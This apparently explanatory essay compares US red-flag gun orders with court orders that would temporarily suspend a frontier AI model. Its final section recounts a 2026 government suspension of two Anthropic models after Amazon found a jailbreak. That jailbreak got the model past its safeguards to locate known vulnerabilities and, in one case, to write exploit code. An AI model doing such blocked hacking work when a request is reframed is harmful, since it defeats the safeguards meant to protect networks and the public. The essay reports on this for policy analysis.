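# Red-flag orders as a model for temporarily suspending a deployed AI model

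## What is a red-flag order, and what would one against an AI model look like?

A red-flag order, often called an "extreme risk protection order" in statutes, is a civil court order that temporarily bars a person from having guns because a judge finds a risk of violence or suicide. A judge can issue the first order after hearing only the side that asks for it (an ex parte order), but in most states it lapses within weeks unless that side proves its case at a hearing. Could the same structure be used to temporarily restrict a frontier AI model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose models? The question matters now because the US government suspended two models of the AI company Anthropic in June 2026 without a hearing, and bills now in Congress would create emergency orders against frontier models.

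Connecticut passed the first red-flag law in 1999, after an accountant at the state lottery shot four people and then himself, according to Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of US politics. California followed in 2014 after a massacre in Isla Vista. Officers there had been in contact with the gunman before the killings, once because of his mother's concerns, but had no legal authority to search for weapons or seize them. Red-flag laws fill this gap, since federal law disarms people with certain criminal or psychiatric records but not someone without such a record who is showing signs of danger now. The orders are modeled on domestic violence restraining orders, according to CriminalDefenseLawyer's *Red Flag Laws*. Maine's law took effect in February 2026, and twenty-one other states already had one, by the count in Maine Morning Star's *Maine’s new red flag law takes effect* (2026). The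 District of Columbia also has one. Six states, including Texas, have passed laws that prevent or limit such orders.

### From petition to expiry

An order starts with a petition. Under the Delaware Code's *Lethal Violence Protective Order* chapter, a police officer who wants guns removed at once files a sworn statement with the Justice of the Peace Court. The officer must allege an immediate and present danger of physical injury to the respondent (the person whose guns would be removed) or to someone else, and must identify where a gun is. Family members can petition too, but only for the slower kind of order that follows a hearing. Anyone who lies in the papers risks a perjury charge. Florida requires a more detailed affidavit, which must set out the specific statements, actions or facts behind the officer's fear, according to the Pasco County Clerk's *Risk Protection Order* page.

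States differ on who can petition for a red-flag order. Giffords (2025), a gun-violence prevention group, compared the laws of twenty-one states and the District of Columbia. It lists only the police as petitioners in Florida, Indiana, New Mexico and Rhode Island, while California also accepts employers, coworkers, teachers and roommates, on certain conditions. Supporters of allowing more petitioners argue that relatives and colleagues often see the warning signs first. The National Rifle Association has objected that such people have "no specific expertise" and "may be mistaken".

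Connecticut has a compromise, which its General Assembly refined in *An Act Concerning Risk Protection Orders or Warrants* (2023). A relative or medical professional cannot ask for the order itself but can apply, under oath, for an investigation. If the court finds a good-faith belief that someone is in danger, the police must investigate immediately. If they find probable cause, they must seek the order within twenty-four hours, or as soon afterwards as they can. In the meantime, the court enters the person under investigation in the federal background-check system as ineligible to buy a gun. The lighter restriction therefore begins on thin evidence, while the heavier one waits until the police have investigated.

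The judge then decides without hearing from the respondent. Delaware's court must take up the request within twenty-four hours, and the respondent has no right to be heard or notified. In Florida, the judge must hold the first hearing on the day of filing or the next business day, by telephone if necessary, according to a state appeals court opinion on FindLaw. The Michigan Legislature's *Extreme Risk Protection Order Act* (2023) allows an officer who is responding to a complaint to request an order by telephone and file the sworn petition within one business day of getting it. The act also requires the judge to give specific written reasons for granting or refusing the order.

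Judges look mostly at conduct. A Connecticut judge must consider the person's recent threats or violence toward themselves or others and any recent cruelty to animals. The judge may also consider factors such as reckless brandishing of a gun, a past involuntary stay in a psychiatric hospital, or drug and alcohol abuse.

The respondent usually learns of the case when the order arrives. In Florida, according to CriminalDefenseLawyer's *Risk Protection Orders*, the respondent must immediately hand over all guns, ammunition and any concealed-carry license. Michigan normally allows twenty-four hours unless the petitioner is a police officer or a health care provider. The respondent there also has one business day to file proof with the court that the guns are gone, and the clerk tells the police if they don't. In Delaware the court can send officers to search for the guns and seize them.

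At the renewal hearing, which comes next, both sides appear and the judge decides whether the restriction continues. Delaware's Superior Court must hold it within fifteen days. The courts can extend the interim order (the first, short one) when the police need more time to serve it or when someone still needs protection, but never past forty-five days in all. The respondent can present evidence and cross-examine witnesses. The petitioner has the burden of proof, and the court must cancel the interim order if the petitioner doesn't meet it. Fourteen days is the most common interval elsewhere, though New York allows only six business days and California twenty-one. Some states hold the hearing sooner for respondents who need a gun for their work. Massachusetts holds it within two days, and Michigan within five if the respondent requests it. This matters for a business respondent because it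 ties the speed of the hearing to how much harm the order does while it lasts.

If the petitioner wins, the court issues a longer order, which in most states can last up to a year. Delaware had the same limit until August 2025, when the Delaware General Assembly's *Senate Bill 82* (2025) raised the maximum to five years. While the order is in force, the respondent may ask once a year to end it early, and must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that the danger is gone. In the last three months, the petitioner may ask for a renewal, which requires a new hearing and lasts up to one more year. If the order is not renewed, it expires, and the police return the guns unless another law forbids it.

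Automatic expiry is common but not universal. Connecticut's order lasts until the respondent successfully petitions a court to end it, although the state's 1999 law had capped the confiscation at one year. New Jersey's order has no end date either, and in Indiana the police keep the guns until a court returns them. The burden of proof can also limit how long an order lasts, so an order with no end date is not necessarily harsher than Delaware's, which has one. A Connecticut respondent can petition from 180 days after the hearing, and the police must then reassess the case. If they find no probable cause, the court cancels the hearing and ends the order. If they do find it, the state has to prove the danger again. In Delaware, a respondent could wait five years before the petitioner has to prove anything further. In Indiana, the respondent carries the burden in the first year and the state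 carries it after that.

### How sure the judge must be

These laws use three standards of proof. The lowest is probable cause, which is also the test for a search warrant. It requires a reasonable factual basis for believing a claim, and can be met even if the claim is less likely than not to be true. Several states use "reasonable cause" or "good cause" for roughly the same standard. Preponderance of the evidence means the claim is more likely than not to be true. The highest is clear and convincing evidence, which requires the judge to find the claim highly probable but is still lower than the "beyond a reasonable doubt" standard used in criminal trials.

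| State | Interim order | Proof needed | Longer order | Proof needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delaware | Usually 15 days, at most 45 | Preponderance | Up to 5 years | Clear and convincing |
| Connecticut | Up to 14 days | Probable cause | Until a court ends it | Clear and convincing |
| Florida | Up to 14 days | Reasonable cause | Up to 1 year | Clear and convincing |
| Oregon | None: the first order runs for 1 year | Clear and convincing | The same order, if the respondent loses or never asks for a hearing | Clear and convincing |
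| Michigan | None: the first order runs for 1 year | Clear and convincing, on the harm from waiting | The same order, if the respondent loses or never asks for a hearing | Preponderance |

In twenty of the twenty-two jurisdictions that Giffords compared, the standard of proof rises between the first order and the hearing, and fifteen of the twenty-two require clear and convincing evidence for the longer order. A mistaken order harms the respondent far more over a year than over two weeks, so the state should have to be surer before imposing the longer one. The evidence should also be better by then, because the petitioner has had two weeks to gather it and the judge has heard the other side. If the case still amounts to no more than a reasonable suspicion, it probably won't get stronger.

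Oregon and Michigan are the exceptions. Oregon requires clear and convincing evidence from the start, and its first order is the long-term one. According to the Oregon Judicial Department's *Notice to Respondent and Request for Hearing* (2022), the order is in effect for a year and respondents have thirty days to contest it. A respondent who requests a hearing gets one within twenty-one days. If the respondent does not request one, the order is confirmed by operation of law, according to the statute reproduced in WomensLaw's *Petition for an extreme risk protection order; hearing; issuance*.

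In Michigan, the judge decides a different question at each stage, under a different standard of proof. To issue an order without notice, the judge must find clear and convincing evidence that the delay needed to notify the respondent would cause immediate and irreparable harm, or that the notice itself would set off the harm. At the hearing, the judge must find by a preponderance of the evidence, a lower standard, that the respondent can reasonably be expected to seriously injure someone in the near future. Michigan thus requires more certainty that the order can't wait for a hearing than that the person is dangerous. Most states don't separate the two questions. For an AI model, the answers could easily differ, since a model might be dangerous in a way that would leave plenty of time for a hearing.

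The standard of proof sets how sure a judge must be that a danger exists, but not how large the danger must be. Connecticut's test is a "risk of imminent personal injury", many other states ask for a "significant danger", and Vermont asks for an "extreme risk". If a judge is highly confident that a respondent has a one-in-twenty chance of shooting someone, whether that is enough for an order depends on the legislature's wording. Gun statutes seldom need to spell this out because judges roughly agree on which threats are serious. There is no such agreement yet about a small chance of a very large harm, which is the kind of risk people most often fear from frontier models, so an AI statute would have to specify both how certain the judge must be and how large the danger must be.

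### The same parts, with a model in place of the gun

In an order against an AI model, the respondent would be the developer, the company that trained the model and controls its release, and the model would take the place of the gun. A gun order takes an ordinary object away from a person who has become dangerous, and nobody at the hearing argues about whether the gun is unusually lethal. An order against a model would instead take an unusually dangerous object out of circulation, even though the company holding it might be behaving well. The harm would come from what strangers could do with the model, or from what it could do by itself once someone had started it.

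Connecticut's list of threats and violent acts is therefore little use as a template for the petition, since the sworn facts would have to be about the model. They might include the results of a capability evaluation, which tests whether a model can do something dangerous, such as find and exploit software flaws. They might also include a working jailbreak, which is a method of getting past a model's safeguards, the refusals, filters and monitoring meant to prevent misuse. Delaware requires the petition to identify where the gun is. A similar rule would be useful for a model, because a judge would need to know whether it runs only on the developer's servers, also on those of cloud companies that resell it, or on the machines of anyone who has downloaded a copy.

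A government agency with staff who can run and interpret such tests would be the natural petitioner in place of the police. It is harder to say who would take the place of the worried relative. Employees, outside testers and security researchers are likely to see trouble early, but so might a rival company, which would profit from the order. Connecticut's compromise looks attractive because it would let people close to the model trigger an investigation by giving a sworn statement of what they know, while only the agency could request the order.

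Surrender would change more, because a developer that runs the model on its own servers would comply by no longer answering outside requests. It would normally keep the weights, the very large set of numbers that make up the trained model, much as if a gun owner kept the gun at home and promised not to let anyone touch it. Checking compliance would matter more than it does with guns, and Michigan's requirement of proof within one business day is a plausible rule to copy. If the developer has already published the weights for download, an order against it can do little more than stop further downloads from its own site.

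When a Delaware order ends, the police return the same guns in the hope that their owner has changed. With an order against a model, the developer would be the same company, but the model or its safeguards might well have changed by the time of the hearing, because engineers had been working on the flaw. If their fix removes the ground for the order, it is a cure. Gun orders have no real equivalent, since no repair to a rifle would answer the case against its owner.

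### What "access" could mean

The broadest order would cut off public access to the model, so that no one outside the developer could run it, whether on a chat website or through the programming interface that other businesses build on. A narrower order would cut off a single user, such as someone who has been using the model to plan break-ins to computer networks. This is closest in form to a gun order because it targets one dangerous person and leaves everyone else alone. It is less pressing than the broader order because developers can already close a user's account without going to court.

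A model can also have its own access, such as permission from developers or users to browse the web, run code, send email or spend money. An order could remove those permissions but still let people ask the model questions. This would make sense if the concern were what the model does unattended.

The main subject is the public's access, which is what "access" means here when used on its own. Public access was at stake in June 2026, and cutting it off does the most damage to people who have done nothing wrong. An order could remove all public access (a suspension) or block only some users, uses or capabilities (a restriction).

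### Where a developer differs from a gun owner

In Oregon and Michigan, a red-flag order stands for a year if the gun owner does not request a hearing. That rule is hard on people who cannot afford a lawyer or do not understand the form, but it would have little effect on an AI developer, which has lawyers and would request a hearing the same afternoon. There is also less reason to keep the proceedings secret from a developer. One reason for not warning a gun owner is that the warning might provoke a shooting, whereas a developer is easy to reach within the hour and has no comparable reason to react with violence. A judge who acts before hearing from the developer will usually have to justify it by how quickly outsiders could do harm with the model. Whether that justification satisfies the Constitution is uncertain, and the answer may differ between a company's product and a person's guns.

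The effect on users is a harder problem. Each red-flag order restricts one respondent. When a Delaware judge forbids a respondent to live with someone who keeps guns, the Delaware Code expressly preserves the gun rights of anyone not subject to the order. A suspension of a widely used model could not include a similar protection for users, because it necessarily takes the model away from them. Millions of people who are not parties to the case might lose a tool they rely on, some of them in hospitals or in the middle of defending a network against an attack.

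The third difference, which may be the most serious for the analogy, is that a model does not become less dangerous just because time passes. Red-flag orders exist for people in "temporary crises", according to BWJP's *ERPO FAQ* (2024), a guide from a US organization that works on domestic violence. An expiry date makes sense because the crisis may well be over by then. A model that can find and exploit software flaws in June will still be able to do it in July. The danger could shrink if the developer found a fix, defenders patched the flaws, or other models caught up, so that this one added little to what an attacker could already do. But if none of these things had happened by the order's expiry date, the order could end with the same model returning to the same users.

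## How have red-flag orders worked in practice?

Petitioners have sought red-flag orders at least 84,003 times since 1999, nearly all of them since 2018, according to *Extreme Risk Laws Save Lives*, a tally by the gun-control advocacy group Everytown. Some states use the orders far more than others. In 2025, New York recorded 5,605 petitions and Hawaii recorded five. Researchers can determine fairly reliably from court files how often judges grant the orders. They have a much harder time establishing what the orders prevent, and they probably can't count how many were unnecessary.

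### How often judges grant the orders

In 2025, the first full calendar year of Michigan's law, petitioners filed 514 requests and judges issued 407 orders, according to the State Court Administrative Office's *Extreme Risk Protection Order Act (2023 PA 38) 2025 Annual Report* (2026). Judges issued 372 of the orders, or 91 percent, without notice to the respondent. A Michigan order runs for a year unless the respondent contests it, and very few do. At least twelve of the 372 respondents had an early hearing, after which judges kept three orders in force and rescinded nine. These counts are minimums because courts don't have to report hearing requests, and the office inferred them from recorded outcomes. Judges rescinded another ten orders on later motions, in which respondents had to prove that they no longer posed a risk.

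These numbers don't show whether most of the orders were well-founded. *Over 400 red flag law orders issued in 2025* (Dailey, 2026) quotes the coalition End Gun Violence Michigan, which argued that the "small number of rescissions shows that most orders were well-founded". An opponent could answer that judges threw out three quarters of the orders that respondents challenged early. But the twelve respondents who had hearings chose to fight, and they probably differed from everyone else. The cases against them may have been weaker, or they may have had lawyers. Others may have stayed away because they accepted the order, couldn't afford help, or faced criminal charges and didn't want to testify.

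Judges were wrong in about 2 percent of the 372 cases if all the orders outside those twelve were sound, and in 75 percent if the others were as weak as the twelve. Even if the twelve had been chosen at random, the sample is so small that the 95 percent confidence interval would run from roughly 43 to 95 percent. A rescission also does not always mean that the first judge made a mistake, because the respondent may have recovered in the meantime and the judge at the hearing applies a different test.

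In Michigan, judges turned down 67 ordinary requests for an order without notice. Fifteen of those petitioners asked for a hearing, and six of them (40 percent) then got their order. These petitioners were also self-selected, so the 40 percent doesn't generalize, but a hearing evidently can help the petitioner as well as the respondent.

In most states, courts must schedule a hearing whether or not the respondent asks for one, which makes the records more informative. Barnard, Betz and colleagues (2025), in *Extreme risk protection order use in six US states*, coded the court files of 6,634 petitions filed up to June 2020. About half described threats against other people and 44 percent described suicidal threats or behavior, with some overlap. Police filed nine in ten petitions. A hearing on the full order took place in 83.5 percent of cases, and 77.5 percent of those hearings ended with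 a full order, so about 65 percent of all petitions led to one.

| State | Petitions filed by police | Interim requests granted | Hearings ending in a full order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida | 99.9% | 98.0% | 94.2% |
| Washington | 88.8% | Not known | 88.1% |
| Colorado | 50.0% | 60.0% | 85.2% |
| California | 97.6% | Not known | 75.8% |
| Maryland | 56.8% | 72.2% | 67.1% |
| Connecticut | 100% | Not known | 50.9% |

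The gaps in the table come from how the states keep records. California and Washington gave the researchers only cases in which a judge had granted an interim order. In Connecticut, police make the request orally, and a refusal leaves no written record. These gaps make it impossible to calculate the share of interim orders that became full orders across all six states. In the sampled Florida cases, judges granted 2,304 interim orders and 2,148 full orders, which gives a rough idea of the share in that state.

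Connecticut's 50.9 percent is mostly not a sign of skeptical judges. Judges there denied 9.4 percent of the full orders and dismissed another 12.1 percent. Most of the rest fall under "other", which the court marks when the guns go to a third party or the respondent agrees to have them destroyed. The "granted" figures in every state also include orders that the respondent did not contest.

Florida's 98 percent grant rate is the best evidence for critics who say judges approve petitions automatically, but it could also mean that the police file only when they have a strong case. Police probably do some filtering, since relatives and partners file many of Maryland's petitions, and judges there deny or dismiss more than a quarter of interim requests. But police also file nearly all of California's petitions, and judges there grant far fewer full orders than in Florida. Only an independent review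 of the case files could show whether Florida's police prepare better cases or its judges ask fewer questions.

Minnesota's figures raise the same difficulty. Its courts granted 95 percent of emergency requests in 2024, according to *‘Red Flag’ Orders* (2025), a report by the local public-safety news network MN CRIME. The network also reports that judges denied roughly 30 percent of filed cases in 2025, and takes this as proof that they look at the evidence. The two rates aren't comparable, because the first covers only emergency requests and the second covers all filed cases in the following year. Everytown counts 137 Minnesota petitions in 2024 and 301 in 2025, so the mix of cases may also have changed.

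### What the orders prevent

The strongest evidence concerns suicide. *Suicide Prevention Effects of Extreme Risk Protection Order Laws in Four States* (Swanson, Zeoli and colleagues, 2024) matched 4,583 people subject to red-flag orders in California, Connecticut, Maryland and Washington to death records. Forty-five had died by suicide, twenty of them with a gun. To estimate how many would have died without the orders, the study first used the number of deaths to estimate the number of attempts. About 90 percent of people who shoot themselves die, compared with 2 percent of those who overdose on drugs, so each overdose death implies about fifty attempts. By this method, the forty-five deaths implied about 816 attempts, nearly all without a gun.

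The researchers then assumed, based on their earlier work, that 39 percent of those attempts would have involved a gun without the orders. About 315 people would then have died instead of forty-five, so the orders would have saved about 270 lives, or one for every seventeen orders. If the share is 28 percent, which other researchers estimated from the deaths of California handgun owners, the result is one life for every twenty-three orders. Among the 2,850 respondents whose petitions mentioned a suicide risk, the result is one life for every thirteen orders at 39 percent, or every eighteen at 28 percent.

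These estimates rest on very few deaths. The method treats one death by cutting or poisoning as a hundred attempts, which by itself adds about thirty-five to the estimate of lives saved. Swanson and colleagues could not calculate confidence intervals, and they had to assume that the orders explain why so few of the attempts involved guns. The method may also underestimate the lives saved, because it does not count people who got help along with the order and never attempted suicide. Miller, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Updated Estimate of the Number of Extreme Risk Protection Orders Needed*, estimated that one life is saved for every twenty-two orders. They used similar reasoning and the deaths of Connecticut respondents, so the agreement is only weak confirmation.

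Studies of whole populations don't need these assumptions. *Extreme Risk Protection Orders and Firearm and Nonfirearm Suicides in the US* (Brown, Kaplan and colleagues, 2026) compares county suicide figures in four states that passed a red-flag law between 2018 and 2020 with those in eight states without such a law. The four states passed no other gun law at the same time or in the year after. The paper estimates that there were 675 fewer gun suicides and finds no measurable increase in suicides by other methods. This is better evidence that the laws reduce gun suicides, although something else that changed in those four states could account for part of the difference.

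Other population studies have less clear results. The working paper *Extreme risk protection order policies and suicide risk among handgun owners* uses records of California voters from 2004 to 2021 and estimates 4.2 fewer suicides per 100,000 handgun owners, but the confidence interval runs from 9.7 fewer to 1.25 more, so there may have been no effect. An earlier study of San Diego County found no significant effect on suicide or violent crime. Swanson and colleagues reply that the county had only 355 orders in four years among 2.6 million people. Even if every seventeen orders prevented one suicide, the total would be about twenty-one, which is easy to miss in a population of that size.

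Mass shootings prompted most of these laws, but the evidence on violence against others is weaker. Pear, Schleimer and colleagues (2026), in *Reduced incidence of arrest following an extreme risk protection order among respondents*, followed 679 Californians who received orders between 2016 and 2019. Police arrested 23.3 percent of them in the six months before the order, 9.9 percent while it was in force and 5.8 percent in the six months after it ended. Adjusted for age, race, gender and the length of each period, the arrest rate was 55 percent lower during the order than before it. The arrest rate for gun violence was 80 percent lower.

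Petitioners usually ask for an order when someone is in crisis, so arrests would probably have fallen afterward anyway, and without a comparison group the study cannot show by how much. At the time of the crisis, police also arrested 15.5 percent of the respondents and started psychiatric holds for 22.7 percent, either of which might have changed what happened next. Arrests fell just as much among respondents whose files recorded no removal of guns, which is the result that least fits the theory behind the law. The courts may have kept poor records, or being taken to court may have sobered respondents. In Washington, by contrast, the share of respondents arrested rose slightly, from 18.0 percent in the year before the order to 19.5 percent while it was in force. Pear and colleagues did find that no respondent legally bought a gun, or tried to, while under an order.

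RAND, a research organization that grades the evidence on gun laws, has become slightly more positive about red-flag laws. Its *Growing Evidence About the Effects of Gun Policies Provides Needed Information* (2020) called the evidence on them inconclusive. The fifth and final edition of its review, published in January (RAND, 2026), covers 207 studies published up to the end of 2024. According to *What 30 years of US gun policy research actually reveals* (Napoletano, 2026), the review found "limited" evidence that these laws reduce gun suicides and suicides overall, a grade below "moderate" and "supportive". The newer county comparison, which somewhat strengthens the case on suicide, came out too late to be included. It is still unclear whether the orders prevent shootings of other people.

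### Prevented harm or false alarm?

If a judge issues a red-flag order and no shooting occurs that year, the court file doesn't show whether the order prevented one or was unnecessary. But if a judge refuses an order and someone dies, the death is likely to become widely known. Judges therefore often learn when they have been too lenient but almost never when they have been too strict, which gives them a reason to grant doubtful requests.

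Defenders of the laws often cite a California study of twenty-one cases in which petitioners used orders to try to prevent mass shootings. None of the cases led to later violence. Everytown concedes that it is hard to measure events that "didn't happen", and the same result would also be likely if people rarely carry out such threats.

Respondents can't say for certain whether an order prevented violence either. *Perceived consequences of extreme risk protection orders* (Pear, Knoepke and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with twenty-four Californians who had been under orders. Fourteen said the order had prevented nothing because they were never going to hurt anyone. One of them, who had been having paranoid delusions at the time, said the gun "would've just sat there". Two thought the order had prevented violence, and one was unsure. The researchers point out that the fourteen may have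 underestimated how dangerous they were, and that the two might have stayed peaceful without the order.

The suicide estimates help clarify what counts as a false alarm. If one order in seventeen prevents a suicide, the other sixteen respondents lost their guns without that benefit, though some of those orders may have prevented other violence. That doesn't make all sixteen orders mistakes. If each of the seventeen people had a 6 percent chance of dying, a judge who put the risk at 6 percent was right about all of them. Whether a 6 percent risk is enough to take someone's guns is a separate question that we can't settle by collecting better data.

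Researchers can check a prediction like this only across a group, by comparing people under orders with similar people who aren't. They could follow respondents after petitions against them failed, or compare people whose cases happened to go to stricter or more lenient judges. None of the studies above does this. Even a good comparison would give only an average, so it wouldn't show whether a particular order had been necessary.

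### Undefended respondents and lasting damage

The critics' best evidence is about the hearing, which is supposed to correct the mistakes of the first stage. At the 498 hearings in the California arrest study, petitioners had a lawyer 75.5 percent of the time and respondents 15.9 percent. Minnesota respondents must pay for their own lawyers. Of the six states that Barnard and colleagues studied, only Colorado provided respondents with a lawyer. Judges there still granted 23 of 27 full orders, but that is too few cases to show whether lawyers help. When most respondents have no lawyer, a high grant rate at the hearing is weak confirmation that the interim orders were sound, because nobody may have seriously challenged the evidence.

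The harm can also outlast the order. One woman told Pear and colleagues that a temporary order over threats of self-harm appeared on her background checks, even though the judge had thrown it out. She said that because of this, landlords had refused to rent to her and she had lost the chance of a job helping children. One man said the order itself had made him think about suicide. These interviewees were volunteers, about one in seven of the people the researchers managed to invite, so their accounts show what can happen but not how often.

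Defenders can reply that most respondents lose their guns for no more than a year, while a missed danger can lead to a death. About nine in ten people survive a suicide attempt without a gun, and those who survive are unlikely to die in a later one. Defenders can also point out that judges refuse some requests, and that Michigan prosecutors charged no petitioner with lying in 2024 or 2025. The argument is strong for suicide, and it holds even if most orders don't prevent a death. But it depends on mistaken orders doing little harm, which would be much harder to ensure with a widely used AI model.

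### Lessons that don't depend on guns

If legislators want the hearing to check the initial order, they should schedule it automatically. In Michigan, where respondents have to request a hearing, the records show one for about 3 percent of the orders issued without notice. The hearing also needs someone able to challenge the evidence. In gun cases the respondent is usually the weaker side, but an AI developer would probably know more about its model than the agency or the judge, so the court might need its own expert.

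Courts should also record every request, including the ones they refuse, with the reasons. Connecticut's refusals are missing from its records, so nobody can calculate how often its judges refuse requests or find out what happened to the people who kept their guns. The record of an order can also keep harming the respondent after a court overturns it. Since 2025 Indiana has let former respondents ask a court to expunge the order if they are no longer dangerous. A company that had won its hearing would have a similar interest in a clear public statement that the grounds for the order had failed.

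Expiry dates need more attention than they get. Of the twenty gun suicides that Swanson and colleagues found, eight happened while an order was in force and twelve happened after the respondents could get their guns back. The researchers suggest a risk assessment before each order expires. Renewals seem to be rare. Michigan judges issued 287 orders in 2024, all due to expire in 2025, and the State Court Administrative Office found at least three that a judge had renewed or extended. Most orders ran out, and the law didn't require anyone to check whether the danger had passed.

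Part of that check would be easier with an order against a model. A developer can keep a suspended model unchanged, so testers can keep examining whether it does what the petition alleged. The tests would have errors, and they couldn't show whether anyone would have used the model to cause harm.

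## What happened when the US government cut off two deployed models without a hearing?

In June 2026 the US government for the first time forced a developer to withdraw frontier models that customers were already using. No court took part. The Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter late on a Friday afternoon, and by about ten that night the company had taken Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 offline. Fable 5 returned to the public nineteen days later, after private negotiations.

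### From launch to shutdown

The two products share one underlying model, and Anthropic released both on June 9. Fable 5 went to the general public with strong safeguards against hacking and other misuse, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of trusted organizations for defensive security work.

Anthropic had let the government test Fable before the launch. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that US officials, the UK's AI Security Institute, private firms and the company's own staff spent thousands of hours in total trying to break the model's safeguards. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) cites a person close to the company who said the government had then approved the release.

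Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, was testing Fable too. Its researchers found a jailbreak that got the model to do security work that its safeguards should have blocked. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On June 11 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on a call with White House officials about another topic. The officials encouraged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and the two spoke that day. Jassy also told Bessent that the hacking abilities of every lab's frontier models were a concern.

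Accounts of the next day differ. An Anthropic source said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company ninety minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" without further details, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). An administration official said the talks had begun early that day and lasted hours. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked for more time and information but did not commit to pulling the model, according to Politico's *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026). Bessent told him this was a "bad decision".

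The letter came at 5:21 p.m. from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. From then on, Anthropic needed a license before any foreign national could use either model, whether that person was abroad, in the United States or on Anthropic's own staff. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone, which turned a restriction on some users into a suspension of both models. Lutnick apparently intended this. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) reports that when Amodei called that night, having realized that the models would have to go offline, Lutnick replied that this was the goal.

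By Sunday, senior Anthropic engineers were in Washington, and more than eighty cybersecurity executives and experts had signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. The talks had stalled by Tuesday. On June 26 Lutnick let Mythos 5 return for approved users, including over a hundred US companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The department lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 came back worldwide the next day.

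### Was using the model an export?

Export controls stop companies from sending sensitive goods or know-how abroad without a license. The Commerce Department usually sets them through published rules, but it can also require a single company to get a license for a particular item by sending it an "is informed" letter. These letters take effect at once, and the department has used them before to block sales of advanced chips to China (Rozenshtein 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*).

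Lutnick cited two legal provisions, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* One lets the department impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets it require a license when an item might reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Neither provision mentions AI models. An export-control expert cited by Reuters said the department had never used the first one before.

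The main legal dispute is whether a person who uses a model over the internet has received an export. US rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreign national in the US as an export to that person's home country (a "deemed export"). But someone who uses Fable only sends a question and gets an answer, while the weights stay on the servers.

Rozenshtein, who wrote before the letter was public and thought its legal basis at least plausible, distinguishes three things that the government might be controlling:

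- **The weights** fit the export rules best. But ordinary users never receive them, so a control on the weights would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees, possibly including researchers whom the company needed to fix the flaw.
- **Dangerous answers** might also count, because the rules define technology to include information necessary to develop or use controlled items. An answer that helps someone build a cyberweapon arguably qualifies. Most answers do nothing of the kind, so to ban all foreign use on this basis the government would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards couldn't be relied on to stop the dangerous ones.
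- **Any use of the model** is the broadest reading and the hardest to defend.

The department's past guidance counts against the broadest reading. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department said that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Those opinions remain on its website, and companies still rely on them, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the department already had that power. The law firm also points out that a provision about military intelligence in named countries is an odd basis for a rule covering all foreigners.

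The government's best reply may be to point to distillation, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. If a foreign lab can copy a model's abilities this way, giving it access is not so different from handing over the technology. The Harvard Law Review essay responds by comparing models to ordinary software. The deemed-export rule covers source code, which people write and read, but not the machine-readable version that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can work back from that version to the source code. This seems right as a reading of the current rules, so distillation is a better argument for changing them than for claiming that they already cover access.

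Legion LegalTech, a California customer that builds software for lawyers, sued the government on June 23 because its developers in Canada had lost access. It described the harm as "immediate, irreparable, and existential", according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Britain's AI Security Institute had also lost access to the models while evaluating them. Anthropic negotiated with the government instead of joining the suit. The government lifted the controls a week after Legion filed, so it could argue that the judge had nothing left to decide. Courts sometimes rule anyway when the government could easily do the same thing again, but this case may well end without a ruling on whether the order was lawful.

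### How serious was the jailbreak?

The day after the shutdown, David Sacks, a Trump adviser and formerly the White House's AI czar, gave the administration's account. He said a trusted partner of both sides had found a way past the safeguards that separate Fable from the unrestricted hacking abilities of Mythos, and that this jailbreak made a cyberweapon operable. By his account, the administration asked Amodei to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and he declined. The government then acted "reluctantly" and wanted to lift the control once Anthropic had patched the flaw, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*. A White House official told Politico that the National Security Agency (NSA) had seen Amazon's findings and that officials felt they had "proof".

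In its June 12 statement, Anthropic described a much smaller problem, a technique that essentially consisted of asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. It said the technique had found a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known and that other public models could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic added that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities, and that every developer's safeguards had narrow weaknesses of this kind. The company argued that if one such weakness were enough to recall a model, no lab could release anything new.

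The company also denies that it refused to help. A source close to it said that officials gave no details in their first call, only the request to pull the model within ninety minutes, and that Anthropic never declined to fix a problem, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026). Both sides may be describing the same conversation, because a careful company would ask for more time if nobody had told it what was wrong, and with a ninety-minute deadline that request is close to a refusal. But Amazon had already notified Anthropic of the jailbreak, so the company probably knew more about the problem than officials told it on the call.

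On June 30, Anthropic acknowledged in *Redeploying Fable 5* that in one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Its first statement had left this out. Anthropic had since tried the same tasks on other models, and many less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could write the same exploit, even its own Claude Haiku 4.5.

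If those results are right, what Amazon found added almost no risk, since an attacker could have got it elsewhere. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but anyone with the report and access to the other models could check it. The experts also said in their open letter that other leading models had the same issue. The government says it ran its own tests, but it published neither those nor Amazon's report when it restored the models.

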